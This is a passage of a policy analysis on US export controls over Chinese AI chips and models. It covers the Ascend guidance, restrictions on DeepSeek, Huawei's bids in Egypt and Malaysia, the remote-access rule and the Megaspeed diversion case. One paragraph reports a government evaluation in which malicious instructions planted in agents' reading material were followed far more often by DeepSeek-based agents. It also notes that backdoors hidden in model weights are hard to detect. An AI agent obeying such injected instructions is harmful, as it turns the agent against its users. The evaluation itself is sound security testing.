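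Progress also varies by tool. Chinese firms have moved fastest in cleaning, etching and deposition, where American companies have the most to lose. The Chinese firms are much further behind in lithography. Another Reuters report that December described a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine in Shenzhen that could generate the light but had not yet made working chips. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. Its builders had used parts from older ASML machines and components from Nikon and Canon.

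That prototype supports both sides of the argument. It suggests that China will try to replace foreign lithography whatever the allies do, which weakens the case for continuing to sell. It also shows that Chinese toolmakers still rely on foreign parts, which is why the sponsors want to cut off their supply of components. Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances MATCH Act* (2026) that without these machines China "likely won't be able to" make its own chips for years. That is plausible for the most advanced chips, but SMIC already makes 7-nanometre chips on scanners it owns.

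The case for a ban is strongest for immersion scanners and their parts, because China can't yet replace them in quantity. It is weaker for etchers that NAURA may soon match, because foreign suppliers would lose revenue and Chinese firms would gain a protected market. Baumgartner's June amendment, with its review of each tool, handles this difference better than the fixed lists of April.

A related worry is that allied toolmakers will design American parts out of their machines. The *de minimis* rule gave them an incentive to do this. The FDPR's component test removes most of that incentive, because even a Japanese etcher with no American parts contains chips made with American equipment. Replacing those chips would require a whole chip supply chain without American tools, which nobody outside China is trying to build. But each American pump or power unit that Tokyo Electron replaced with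 a Japanese one would still slightly weaken the threat of losing American supplies.

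## Keeping Chinese chips and models out of partner countries

Controls on chipmaking tools limit how many AI chips Huawei can make. American officials and companies also want to limit where Huawei can sell them, and some want partner countries to turn away Chinese AI models and Chinese data-centre builders. The restrictions they want would affect different people and need different laws, but news reports tend to group them together as a ban on "Chinese AI".

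### What a government could exclude

Bans on Chinese chips and Chinese builders would not affect a locally owned data centre in Malaysia that uses Nvidia chips to run a DeepSeek model. Conversely, Huawei could build a data centre that Egyptian civil servants use only to run an American open model, such as Meta's Llama.

| Target | Who would have to act | Under what law |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips in data centres | The host government for a general ban; the operator if Washington makes it a condition of buying American chips | The host's security, import or procurement law; conditions on a US export licence |
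| Chinese models in government or sensitive work | The government as an employer; regulators of banks, power grids and personal data | Internal security directives, sector rules, data-protection law |
| Chinese firms as builders or operators | The host government | Procurement rules, investment screening, telecoms security law |

Export licences are the main way the United States can influence whether partner countries use Chinese chips and models. They help only where buyers need a licence and want American chips, so a ministry that plans to use Huawei for everything has less to lose if it is refused one.

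Host governments may also lack the legal powers to keep Chinese chips and models out. Britain's Telecommunications (Security) Act 2021 lets ministers restrict Huawei in public telecoms networks, but not in a private company's data centre. Investment screening in many countries covers takeovers, so a Chinese firm that builds a new data centre may escape review.

### OpenAI's two requests

OpenAI's March 2025 submission to the White House addresses Chinese technology in two places. One is a list of ways to expand American market share in Tier I, the submission's top group of countries, where Lehane says US diplomacy should "coordinate global bans on CCP-aligned AI infrastructure, including Huawei chips" (CCP is the Chinese Communist Party).

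A separate list covers security requirements that "could" apply to Tier I data centres. One is a ban on using Chinese-produced equipment, such as Huawei's Ascend chips, and models that "violate user privacy and create security risks".

The global ban would apply to every data centre in a country, including those with no American technology to protect, and its place in the list suggests a commercial purpose. Lehane does not define "CCP-aligned", which could mean every Chinese supplier or only those that the party directs. The security condition is narrower and easier to defend. OpenAI has an obvious reason not to put its model weights in a building full of Huawei equipment, and could rule this out by contract without any new law. But the wording does not make clear whether all Chinese models count as a threat to privacy or only those shown to be one.

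Some press accounts overstated the security condition. TechRadar's *OpenAI calls on US government to ban DeepSeek* reported a request to ban DeepSeek in "governments, military, and intelligence services". The article later quotes the security condition correctly; it concerns data centres and names no Chinese developer. Elsewhere, Lehane warns of "significant risk" in building on DeepSeek's models in critical infrastructure and other high-risk uses. The confusion may come from a neighbouring condition, which forbids data centres to work for Chinese military and intelligence services.

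### The warning about Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, the day it announced the end of the diffusion rule, BIS tried to discourage the use of Huawei's chips through existing US law. BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) relies on the rule against dealing in illegally exported goods, and the argument runs as follows:

1. An advanced chip designed by a Chinese company was probably designed with American software or made on machines derived from American technology. The FDPR therefore probably puts it under US jurisdiction, even if a Chinese factory made it.
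2. The designer probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send back the finished chips. If certain companies on the Entity List took part, that required a licence too.
3. Unless someone obtained those licences, the chip's production broke US law.
4. General Prohibition 10 forbids anyone to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item while knowing that such a violation has occurred or is highly probable.
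5. The guidance tells the whole world that the probability is high, so a later buyer cannot easily plead ignorance.

The guidance names the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, and applies to any Chinese chip that meets the 3A090 thresholds. Penalties include prison, fines and loss of access to American exports. Buyers are supposed to ask the supplier for proof of the licences, which Huawei is unlikely to have. Kharon, which sells data on sanctions risk, said the guidance made Ascend chips "radioactive". BIS makes an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

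In *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, Peter Lichtenbaum (2025), a lawyer who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, traces the method to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. BIS published a list of aircraft that had apparently flown into Russia in breach of US rules, so any company that then refuelled or repaired one of them could no longer claim not to have known. That list identified individual planes, whereas the Ascend guidance presumes a violation for a whole class of chips.

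According to Lichtenbaum, BIS officials went further when they spoke to industry groups, saying that a company could break the rule by supplying any part that someone else would put into a server with an Ascend chip, or by updating software that supports the chip. He finds the legal basis unclear, since a firm that sells a cooling fan is arguably not using or servicing the processor next to it. If the broad reading held up in court, it would matter more than the ban on use, because Huawei's servers have to work with other companies' software and equipment.

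BIS's first press statement was blunter than the guidance, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls. Within days BIS replaced this with a reference to the "risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, The Japan Times reported. The new wording fits the legal argument better, because BIS was presuming violations it had not proved for each chip. The change made little practical difference to a cautious company, since the penalties stayed the same. China's commerce ministry likewise said that the substance had not changed, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2025).

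The ministry also accused Washington of undermining trade talks the two countries had just held in Geneva. Two days later, a ministry spokesperson threatened companies directly, saying that anyone who helps enforce the American measure risks breaking Chinese law, including the law against foreign sanctions (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). The United States could therefore penalize a Singaporean bank with a branch in Shanghai for financing a purchase of Ascend chips, and China could penalize it for refusing.

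China has since strengthened that threat. Jones Day's *Caught in the Crossfire* (2026) describes two 2026 decrees that expanded China's powers to retaliate. That year Beijing also issued its first order under 2021 rules that let it forbid Chinese people and organisations from complying with foreign restrictions. Still, Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) describes Beijing's approach as measured, because it used the older rules rather than a newer decree that arguably reaches further abroad.

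There is no prominent case of BIS punishing a foreign buyer for using an Ascend chip. The agency has had few possible targets, since nobody had confirmed any export of the chips by August 2026, and most users are in China, beyond its reach. The warning may have had some effect without penalties. In May 2025 Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a plan to install 3,000 Ascend chips, and her office withdrew the remarks the next day. By September 2026, though, people familiar with the matter had told Bloomberg that Malaysia was seriously considering Huawei's chips.

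### Governments that have restricted DeepSeek

Governments have acted faster against Chinese models than against Chinese chips, mainly because they can tell their own staff what to install. Most early restrictions came within weeks of DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025.

| Government | Date | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | January 2025 | The data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data |
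| United States | From January 2025 | Several states, starting with Texas, and federal bodies such as NASA barred it from official devices; in December 2025 Congress told the Pentagon to remove it |
| Taiwan | February 2025 | No use in government agencies, state schools or critical infrastructure |
| Australia | February 2025 | No DeepSeek apps or services on federal government systems and devices |
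| South Korea | February 2025 | No new downloads of the app for about ten weeks; several ministries also blocked it on their computers |
| Czech Republic | July 2025 | No DeepSeek products in the state administration |

Only Italy and South Korea restricted DeepSeek for the general public, and South Korea's restriction lasted only until DeepSeek changed how it handled personal data. Australian companies may still use DeepSeek, and Australian civil servants may use it on their private phones. In Germany, Berlin's data-protection commissioner asked Apple and Google in June 2025 to consider removing the app from their stores.

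The measures are also narrow in that they mostly name DeepSeek, although Alibaba's Qwen and Moonshot's Kimi models come from companies under the same Chinese laws. A government worried about those laws has little reason to single out DeepSeek, except that a short list is easier to enforce.

### Models that anyone can download

People who use DeepSeek's app or website send their questions to the company's servers, and according to its privacy policy, the company stores data in China. But DeepSeek also publishes the weights of models such as R1, so anyone with enough computing power can run a copy themselves. Microsoft and Amazon offered R1 on their own cloud services within days of its release.

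DeepSeek's app and its published weights carry different risks. Lehane argues that DeepSeek users give up their privacy because Chinese law can force the company to hand over their data. That is a good argument against the app, but it does not apply to a hospital in Warsaw that runs R1 on its own machines with no connection to DeepSeek. Lehane also worries that Beijing could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That risk does apply to published weights, although DeepSeek cannot alter a copy the hospital has already downloaded.

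The Czech cyber-security agency made roughly this distinction in its July 2025 warning, which exempted open models that run locally without contacting DeepSeek's servers, provided that outsiders can examine the code.

Local copies of a model can still be unsafe. In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government testing body, compared DeepSeek's models with American ones. It ran them as agents, which carry out tasks such as handling email, and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to follow those instructions than agents built on the leading American models. This is evidence of weak protection, which users may be able to strengthen, and not of deliberate sabotage. A flaw deliberately trained into the weights would be much harder to find, because nobody can yet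 determine a model's full behaviour by inspecting its weights.

A ban can remove an app from stores, block a website and stop large cloud companies from offering a model. It can also keep a model out of public contracts, where officials can require suppliers to state which models they use. It cannot recall copies that people already have. A data-centre operator could scan for files identical to the published model files, but a tenant who has retrained or compressed the model will have different files. An operator that only rents out computing power may also have no right to inspect its tenants' files.

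Legislators would also have to decide what makes a model Chinese. Along with R1, DeepSeek released a version of Meta's Llama that it had trained further on answers from R1. The American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to remove Chinese censorship and published the result. A rule based on who last modified the weights would ban DeepSeek's Llama and allow Perplexity's R1, while a rule based on who trained the original model would do the opposite.

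Lehane also suggests making open models readily available to developers in partner countries, which would reduce the appeal of Chinese ones without anyone having to police downloads. OpenAI released two open models in August 2025. For developers who want to run and modify a model cheaply, a good American alternative is probably a stronger reason to avoid Chinese models than a ban that is hard to enforce.

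### The campaign against Huawei's telecoms equipment

Washington began a similar effort in 2018, when it pressed allies to keep Huawei out of their 5G mobile networks, arguing that Beijing could use the equipment to spy or cause breakdowns. Australia, Japan and New Zealand kept Huawei out early. By the end of 2020 the State Department counted more than 50 countries in its "Clean Network" campaign, but countries could join without removing any equipment. In June 2023 the European Commission found that only 10 of the EU's 27 members had used their powers to restrict risky suppliers.

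| Country | Decision | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Australia | August 2018: no Huawei in 5G | None needed, as operators had yet to build the networks |
| United Kingdom | July 2020: remove Huawei from 5G | End of 2027 |
| Sweden | October 2020: remove Huawei from 5G | January 2025 |
| Germany | July 2024: remove Huawei from the central 5G network and replace its management software elsewhere | End of 2026 for the central network, end of 2029 for the software |

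Removing Huawei equipment was slow and expensive where the company was already well established. The British government expected its decisions on Huawei to cost up to £2 billion and delay 5G by two to three years. In the United States, Congress set aside $1.9 billion in 2020 to help mostly small, rural carriers replace Chinese equipment. Their approved costs came to nearly $5 billion. Congress did not cover the remaining $3 billion until December 2024, and in the meantime some carriers still had equipment that the government had told them to remove without funding its replacement.

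European operators still resist excluding Chinese suppliers. They argue that it would be costly and leave them dependent on expensive local suppliers, chiefly Ericsson and Nokia (Reiners 2026, *New US Chip Controls Squeeze Europe*). In 2019 the mobile industry's trade body, GSMA, estimated that a ban would cost Europe €55 billion, including higher prices as well as replacement work. That estimate came from companies that wanted to keep buying from Huawei. The European Commission nevertheless proposed in January 2026 to make removal compulsory within three years of the EU listing a supplier as high-risk.

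Export controls can succeed where diplomacy has not, as Britain's decision on Huawei shows. In January 2020 Britain resisted American pressure and let Huawei supply up to 35 per cent of the less sensitive parts of its 5G networks. In May BIS extended the FDPR to cut Huawei off from chips made with American technology. Britain's cyber-security agency then advised that it could no longer vouch for Huawei equipment, which would have to be redesigned around other chips, and the government reversed its policy within two months. Controls on chipmaking tools could have a similar effect on buyers of Ascend chips, who need to know that Huawei will still be able to supply replacements in three years.

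Excluding Huawei's AI chips should be much cheaper than removing its antennas, because hardly anyone outside China owns the chips. Even a late ban would be less disruptive, since data-centre owners tend to replace their chips after about five years anyway. But countries that gave up Huawei's antennas could buy from Swedish, Finnish or South Korean suppliers, whereas a government that gives up Huawei's AI chips will, for now, almost certainly depend on American ones.

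### Can Huawei supply partner countries?

Huawei does not publish how many AI chips it makes. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that the company could make no more than 200,000 that year. In September 2025, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its 910C chips in 2026. The two figures are hard to compare because one is an adversary's estimate and the other is a company's target.

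Each Huawei 910C performs roughly 780 trillion 16-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of about 12,500. If Huawei met the target, the year's output would total 7.5 billion TPP, equal to that of 125,000 of Nvidia's GB300s. This comparison overstates the GB300's advantage because its TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, which the 910C does not offer. At 16 bits, Huawei's output would equal closer to 190,000 GB300s. Both figures are smaller than the 300,000 advanced chips that Washington has agreed to let Qatar alone buy through 2028.

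Huawei can make up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that Huawei's CloudMatrix system, which links 384 910Cs, delivers about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system but draws nearly four times the electricity. A Gulf state with cheap power might accept the higher electricity use. But this approach doesn't ease the shortage of chips, because each system needs more than five times as many processors as Nvidia's.

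Chinese customers want those processors too. The Star's *Chinese AI chips to capture 88% of home market by 2028* (2026) reports that the bank UBS expects access to manufacturing capacity and key components to decide which chipmakers do best over the next one to two years. As long as manufacturing capacity limits supply, each chip Huawei sends to Cairo is one fewer for Chinese AI companies. Beijing might still favour a few exports for diplomatic reasons.

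*Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* (Stan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Huawei offered buyers in the Gulf and South-East Asia only a couple of thousand processors. It offered its second-best model because it could not make enough 910Cs, and it completed no sale. In August 2026 it offered Egypt a better product, including 1,408 chips from its new 950 series for training and 600 more chips for running models, all to be ready in 12 months.

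The offer was tiny. Huawei rates the 950 at about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, a TPP of 8,000. If all 2,008 chips were 950s, they would total 16 million TPP, about the same as 1,000 H100s or 270 GB300s. That would be useful for a university system or a government chatbot but far too little to train a leading model. Stan suggests a sale would matter mainly as proof that foreigners want the chips and that Huawei can deliver them.

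### Buying from both sides

The State Department responded to the Egyptian bid by trying to assemble a rival offer from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft. President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in early September and agreed with President Abdel Fattah al-Sissi to expand cooperation on AI. Soon afterwards Egypt announced a 200-megawatt data centre built on Nvidia technology, according to *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* (Lee, 2026). The reported price was $1 billion. Reuters' figures for Saudi Arabia imply a price of about $29,000 per GB300. At that price, even a tenth of the $1 billion would buy some 3,500 of them, with about 13 times the capacity of the Huawei offer.

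The two projects are so different in size that Egypt could have both. Lee finds the same combination across the Middle East, where Chinese companies have signed dozens of technology agreements, many for surveillance and smart cities, while American companies get the largest AI data-centre deals.

Malaysia has gone furthest towards a formal split. In September 2026 it was leaning towards Huawei for a 2-billion-ringgit project (about $490 million) to give the country more control over its own data, according to *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026), a Bloomberg story in Deccan Chronicle. Telekom Malaysia, whose largest shareholder is a state investment fund, manages the project. Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project* identifies the chip under consideration as the 910C. BIS had named that chip in its warning.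 Malaysia would have been the first foreign government known to choose Chinese AI chips over American ones.

In late October, US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim and asked him to include American companies in the project. Free Malaysia Today's *Malaysia said to grant US request on AI project to counter China* (2026) reports that Malaysia is preparing two systems, one American and one Chinese. 凤凰网's *马来西亚拟建两套主权AI系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the same Bloomberg reporting, adds that Washington offered $50 million towards the American system. IBM would lead the suppliers, which include Nvidia and Amazon's cloud business, and US chip restrictions would not hold the project up.

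Rubio asked for much less than OpenAI's global ban. He pointed out that Malaysia had given Ericsson the contract for its second 5G network and then let Huawei join. He reasoned that if Malaysia could make room for a Chinese company in telecoms, it should make room for Americans in AI. He was asking for a share of the project and accepting that Huawei might have the rest.

The American contribution is modest as well. The whole $50 million would buy Malaysia about 1,750 GB300s, with nothing left for buildings or power. Malaysian officials were unhappy with the request but prepared to accept it. They now have to work out how the two systems will work together and which government data, including secrets, each will hold. Any connection between the systems would be a security problem for both suppliers, since an intruder in one might reach the other.

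American controls were also making Malaysia's choice harder. The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported a halt in late November, as Washington tried to stop Chinese companies from using chips in Malaysia and its neighbours. Two days earlier, AsiaOne's *US chip curbs won't impact Malaysia's China ties, PM says* (2026) reported Anwar's assurance that the new curbs would not deter Malaysia from working with Chinese firms. A buyer that cannot count on deliveries from Nvidia has a good reason to keep Huawei as a second supplier, even if Huawei's products are inferior.

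### Security and choice

The security case for excluding Chinese chips is strongest where the supplier keeps some access after the sale. Huawei's engineers would maintain an Ascend cluster, and the company's software updates would run on machines that might hold tax records or military plans. The Chinese government could order Huawei to misuse that access. A buyer can reduce the risk by testing updates and keeping the cluster off the internet, but few governments have the staff to do this well. The risk is much lower for a chip that runs weather forecasts in an isolated data centre.

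Supporters of a wider ban also want to deny Huawei the revenue and experience that would help it make better chips. This would mean keeping its products out of the weather centre too. It would also be a greater demand on the partner country, which would give up a supplier to preserve America's lead over China rather than to protect its own safety. Reiners argues that European governments do not share an interest in preserving that lead, and that the EU benefits when Chinese developers compete with American laboratories that keep their models closed.

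Dependence on American suppliers also carries risks. In 2026 the White House decided to keep foreigners from using the most advanced American AI models, then quickly reversed itself. The Star's *Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of American tech 'kill switch'* (2026) describes a cable, seen by Reuters, asking American diplomats to counter the fear that Washington could switch off technology it had sold. A minister who remembers that decision may see some value in a Chinese system that works less well but that Washington cannot turn off.

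Egypt and Malaysia both received American offers after Huawei appeared as a competitor. One person familiar with conversations in Anwar's administration told Bloomberg that the government regarded any decision as purely commercial, according to a Ukrainian translation of the story (Сизов, 2026, *Малайзія розглядає чіпи Huawei для проєкту штучного інтелекту, попри попередження США*). If so, considering Huawei made commercial sense. A country that had already agreed to a ban would have had less to bargain with. Other governments therefore have a reason to invite a Huawei bid before they talk to Washington.

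A narrower exclusion, such as one covering only data centres that hold government secrets or the weights of American models, would be easier for partners to accept. It would give most of the security benefit while restricting partners' choices far less, though it would disappoint those who want to deny Huawei customers. Huawei has so few Ascend chips to spare that it would probably not sell many to the rest of the market for the next year or two anyway.

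## Chips used from abroad and chips that go astray

Excluding Huawei from Malaysia would do little to slow Chinese AI companies if they could use Malaysia's Nvidia chips instead. Someone can smuggle the chips to China, which officials call diversion, or a Chinese company can use them over a network while they stay in a Malaysian data centre, which is remote access. Diversion of advanced chips to China has been illegal since October 2022, but renting them from abroad was generally lawful until BIS restricted it in November 2026.

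### How chips reach a restricted developer

Diversion usually starts with an ordinary sale. Suppose a trading company in Singapore orders 100 Nvidia servers and names a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, as the user. The servers go to a warehouse in Johor, where a second company relabels them, declares them as ordinary computer parts and ships them to Hong Kong. The manufacturer has a signed certificate and Malaysian customs has a plausible declaration. In December 2025 US prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, partly by replacing Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand.

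Companies can use chips remotely without false paperwork. The Wall Street Journal reported in November 2025 that Indosat, an Indonesian telecoms company, had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips for a data centre in Jakarta, and that INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, would use them. The buyer was Indonesian and the chips were staying in Indonesia, so the deal appeared to comply with US rules at the time.

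American officials depend on the partner country to detect either route. Its customs officers can inspect shipments, but to find out who logs in to a server after it is installed, investigators need the operator's contracts and usage records, and company registers that show who owns the customer. Inspectors can count the servers in a building if they are allowed in, but some of the servers may be fake. In March 2026, US prosecutors alleged that people diverting Supermicro servers through South-East Asia had set up thousands of dummy servers for auditors to see.

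The partner may also have no law against the conduct Washington objects to. Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). It prosecutes lies told on its territory, such as a false statement to a supplier about where servers will end up. Between February 2025 and July 2026 it charged four people and four companies with offences that each carry up to 20 years in prison. A dealer who sent chips to China without lying to anyone in Singapore might have broken only American law.

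### The guidance on Chinese subsidiaries

On 31 May 2026 BIS told exporters that they needed a licence to sell advanced chips to an overseas subsidiary of a Chinese company. That had been the rule since November 2023, but many sellers were no longer sure it applied. The doubt came from the way BIS had rearranged its regulations:

1. In 2023 BIS put the requirement in a section on end users.
2. In January 2025 the diffusion rule moved the requirement for the most powerful chips, including the H100, into a new worldwide licence requirement. The version for weaker chips stayed where it was.
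3. In May 2025 BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule's new requirements.
4. A seller with an order from a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary could then argue that the only provision requiring a licence was part of a rule that BIS had promised to ignore.

BIS rejected this argument because the requirement was older than the diffusion rule, so a promise about new requirements did not cover it. That is the better reading of the text, but BIS took a year to give it. The doubt mattered most in countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies were expanding and other buyers needed no licence. A Chinese company's subsidiary in the UAE would have needed a licence anyway because of its location.

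*What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* (Liu, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry accused the United States of abusing export controls and disrupting chip supply chains, while trade lawyers thought the guidance clarified an existing rule. BIS said that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require genuine data-centre operators who otherwise followed the regulations to stop using or servicing chips that had already arrived. It also reminded sellers of the procedure for reporting their own violations.

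The guidance covered only sales, so a Chinese subsidiary that could not buy 3,000 H100s could still rent them from a nearby Malaysian company. Liu describes Chinese technology companies turning to South-East Asian data centres to train their next models.

### The rule on remote access

BIS's interim final rule of November 2026 addresses the renting of chips from abroad. BIS says the rule aims to bring the protections on remote access into line with those on physical shipments. BIS kept its position that supplying computing power over a network is not an export, and attached the new licence requirement to the chips instead.

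A company now needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data centre that supplies more than 12 million aggregate TPP to companies from Macau or D:5 countries. The ultimate-parent test and the broad definition of knowledge apply here too. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that BIS expects sellers and data centres to investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. A server maker that sells to an operator in Johor therefore has to ask who rents the machines. According to the Federal Register, BIS had already imposed a similar duty in January 2026, when it required companies to screen remote users as a condition of licences to sell certain chips to China.

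Most H100 servers hold eight chips, so an operator can supply Chinese customers with up to 94 such servers without crossing the threshold. Newer chips reach it in much smaller numbers, since each rack of 72 GB300s has a TPP of about 4.3 million.

| Supplied to Chinese customers | Aggregate TPP | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 94 servers, 752 H100s | 11.9 million | No |
| 95 servers, 760 H100s | 12.03 million | Yes |
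| 500 H100s at each of two unlinked sites | 7.9 million per site | No |
| The same two sites, linked | 15.8 million | Yes |
| 2 racks, 144 GB300s | 8.6 million | No |
| 3 racks, 216 GB300s | 13.0 million | Yes |

INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips in Jakarta come to about 92 million TPP, more than seven times the threshold.

A cluster just below the line is still useful. DeepSeek reported that it trained V3, the model underlying R1, in about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic as fast as H100s. At that rate, 752 H100s could repeat the run in about five months. V3 dates from December 2024 and is far behind today's best models, but many companies would want a cluster that could train it.

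The two-site cases in the table depend on BIS's definition of linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. The definition should cover an operator that splits one training cluster between two buildings. It is less likely to cover a Chinese company that rents 700 H100s from each of ten unrelated operators. That company would struggle to train one large model across all ten sites, but could easily run finished models on them, because each site can process users' requests independently. Morrison Foerster expects the public comments to focus on the threshold and the method of adding up sites.

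The rule also covers changes of use after the chips arrive. If a Malaysian operator imported 2,000 H100s in 2025 for local banks and rents 800 of them to a Chinese developer in 2027, that change can count as a transfer within Malaysia and require a licence. The requirement can still apply if the operator bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The operator also cannot avoid it by putting the chips into a foreign-made server, because BIS does not apply the *de minimis* rule here.

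Data centres that already supplied Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Otherwise they will "face future export restrictions". This is an odd penalty for operating without a required licence, and may reflect uncertainty about BIS's power over services that began lawfully. Morrison Foerster thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of earlier deployments could be challenged. The deadline falls four weeks after public comments close, so operators will probably have to apply before they know whether BIS will change the rule.

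Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that BIS exempted recommendation systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people. The exemption spares TikTok's video feed and Chinese shopping apps much of the disruption. But a customer can switch the same chips from recommending videos to training a language model, and an operator that only rents out machines may not be able to tell.

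Congress may require a similar control by law. The House passed a Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS explicit authority over such services. The defence bill released in December would make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access, according to Shepardson and Freifeld. If the bill passes, a later administration could not drop the requirement as easily as BIS dropped the diffusion rule.

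### Five countries on a new list

In the same rule, BIS introduced a licence requirement for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transferred within those countries. Unlike the remote-access control, it applies to small orders and to buyers with no Chinese customers, so a Bangkok hospital's order for eight H100s would need a licence. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, determined that the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion.

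Buyers need no licence if they or their ultimate parents have their headquarters in the United States, as long as the seller reports the transactions every month. Microsoft can therefore bring chips into its data centres in Johor without a licence, while YTL, a Malaysian company building Nvidia-based data centres in the same state, needs one. US courts have jurisdiction over American owners, though an American operator can also have dishonest customers.

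The South-East Asian countries have all featured in public accounts of diversion or Chinese remote use. Brazil is a less obvious choice because it is far from the known smuggling routes, but TikTok, whose parent ByteDance is Chinese, has announced a very large data centre in the state of Ceará. Remote use may have been the greater concern there, although the separate control on data centres already covers remote use anywhere in the world.

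According to Stan, BIS also warned governments that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, more licence requirements or additions to the Entity List.

### Megaspeed

The best-known suspected case of diversion involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that runs Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. It split off from 7Road, a Chinese games company, in 2023. US officials suspect it of helping to move Nvidia's most powerful chips to China. Megaspeed denies this, and as of early December 2026 nobody had proved the allegation in court.

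The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, according to a joint statement with the Justice Department reported in AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026). In June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and US agents inspected the company and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department later took charge of a criminal investigation.

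Singapore had started its own inquiry in February 2025 into suspected false declarations about servers exported through Singapore to Malaysia. The Ministry of Home Affairs says it learned of the US government's interest only on the day of the American inspection, 24 June. To find out whether the servers had left Malaysia, the police needed records from abroad, including from Supermicro, the servers' American supplier. They asked US authorities for help with Supermicro in July 2025 and repeatedly from September, but say they received little. In February 2026 they concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence involving the declarations. But they found that she had knowingly played down her role in Megaspeed, so they gave her a warning and barred her from returning. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

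The most specific public evidence is Bloomberg's reporting, summarised in *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026). According to Malaysian trade records, Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300s in November 2025, five months after Nvidia says it stopped all sales to the company. Those chips total about 1.05 billion TPP, a third more than the diffusion rule's basic three-year cap for a whole country. Nvidia says Commerce has since allowed it to send Megaspeed parts and replacements, but that seems unlikely to explain a purchase of that size. The chips may have come from server makers or resellers that the ban did not cover.

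Bloomberg also found that Nvidia gave US officials a figure 50,000 too low for the chips Megaspeed had bought through hardware partners. Nvidia told the officials it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. In November 2025 Nvidia said its checks had found everything in place. The next month it said it had looked in more warehouses, but did not say how many chips they held.

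Megaspeed issued its first detailed denial on 23 December 2025, saying that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had all inspected it over six months and found no evidence of illegal transfers, according to China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026). Nvidia has also said that the diversion claims were investigated and "debunked" in 2025. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 Megaspeed announced it had hired an American law firm to take a full inventory of its chips. Three days later, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Says Alice Huang Left in 2025 and Opens Internal Probe* (2026), it called the press reports "not supported by verifiable evidence" and said that Huang, one of its executives, had left in August 2025. Her alleged links to Chinese intelligence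 came up in the debate over the defence bill, but Singapore did not investigate her for espionage.

On 23 November 2026 BIS announced it was adding Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List. BIS applies a presumption of denial to any licence application to supply them, even with spare parts. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) points out that BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion and did not say that any diversion had occurred.

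The trade records and the faulty count are good evidence that neither Nvidia nor BIS knew where a large number of chips were, but they do not show that the chips went to China. Some may have been in storage or in data centres that Nvidia had not visited, and Megaspeed could lawfully have rented chips to Chinese customers at the time. The inventory may settle part of this, although a count in late 2026 may not show where each chip was a year earlier.

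### How many chips go missing?

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. Their study, *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), was published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. They relied largely on press reports and had to make assumptions about how much smuggling those reports missed. The wide range fairly reflects the evidence, and the median deserves less confidence than people usually give it when they quote it.

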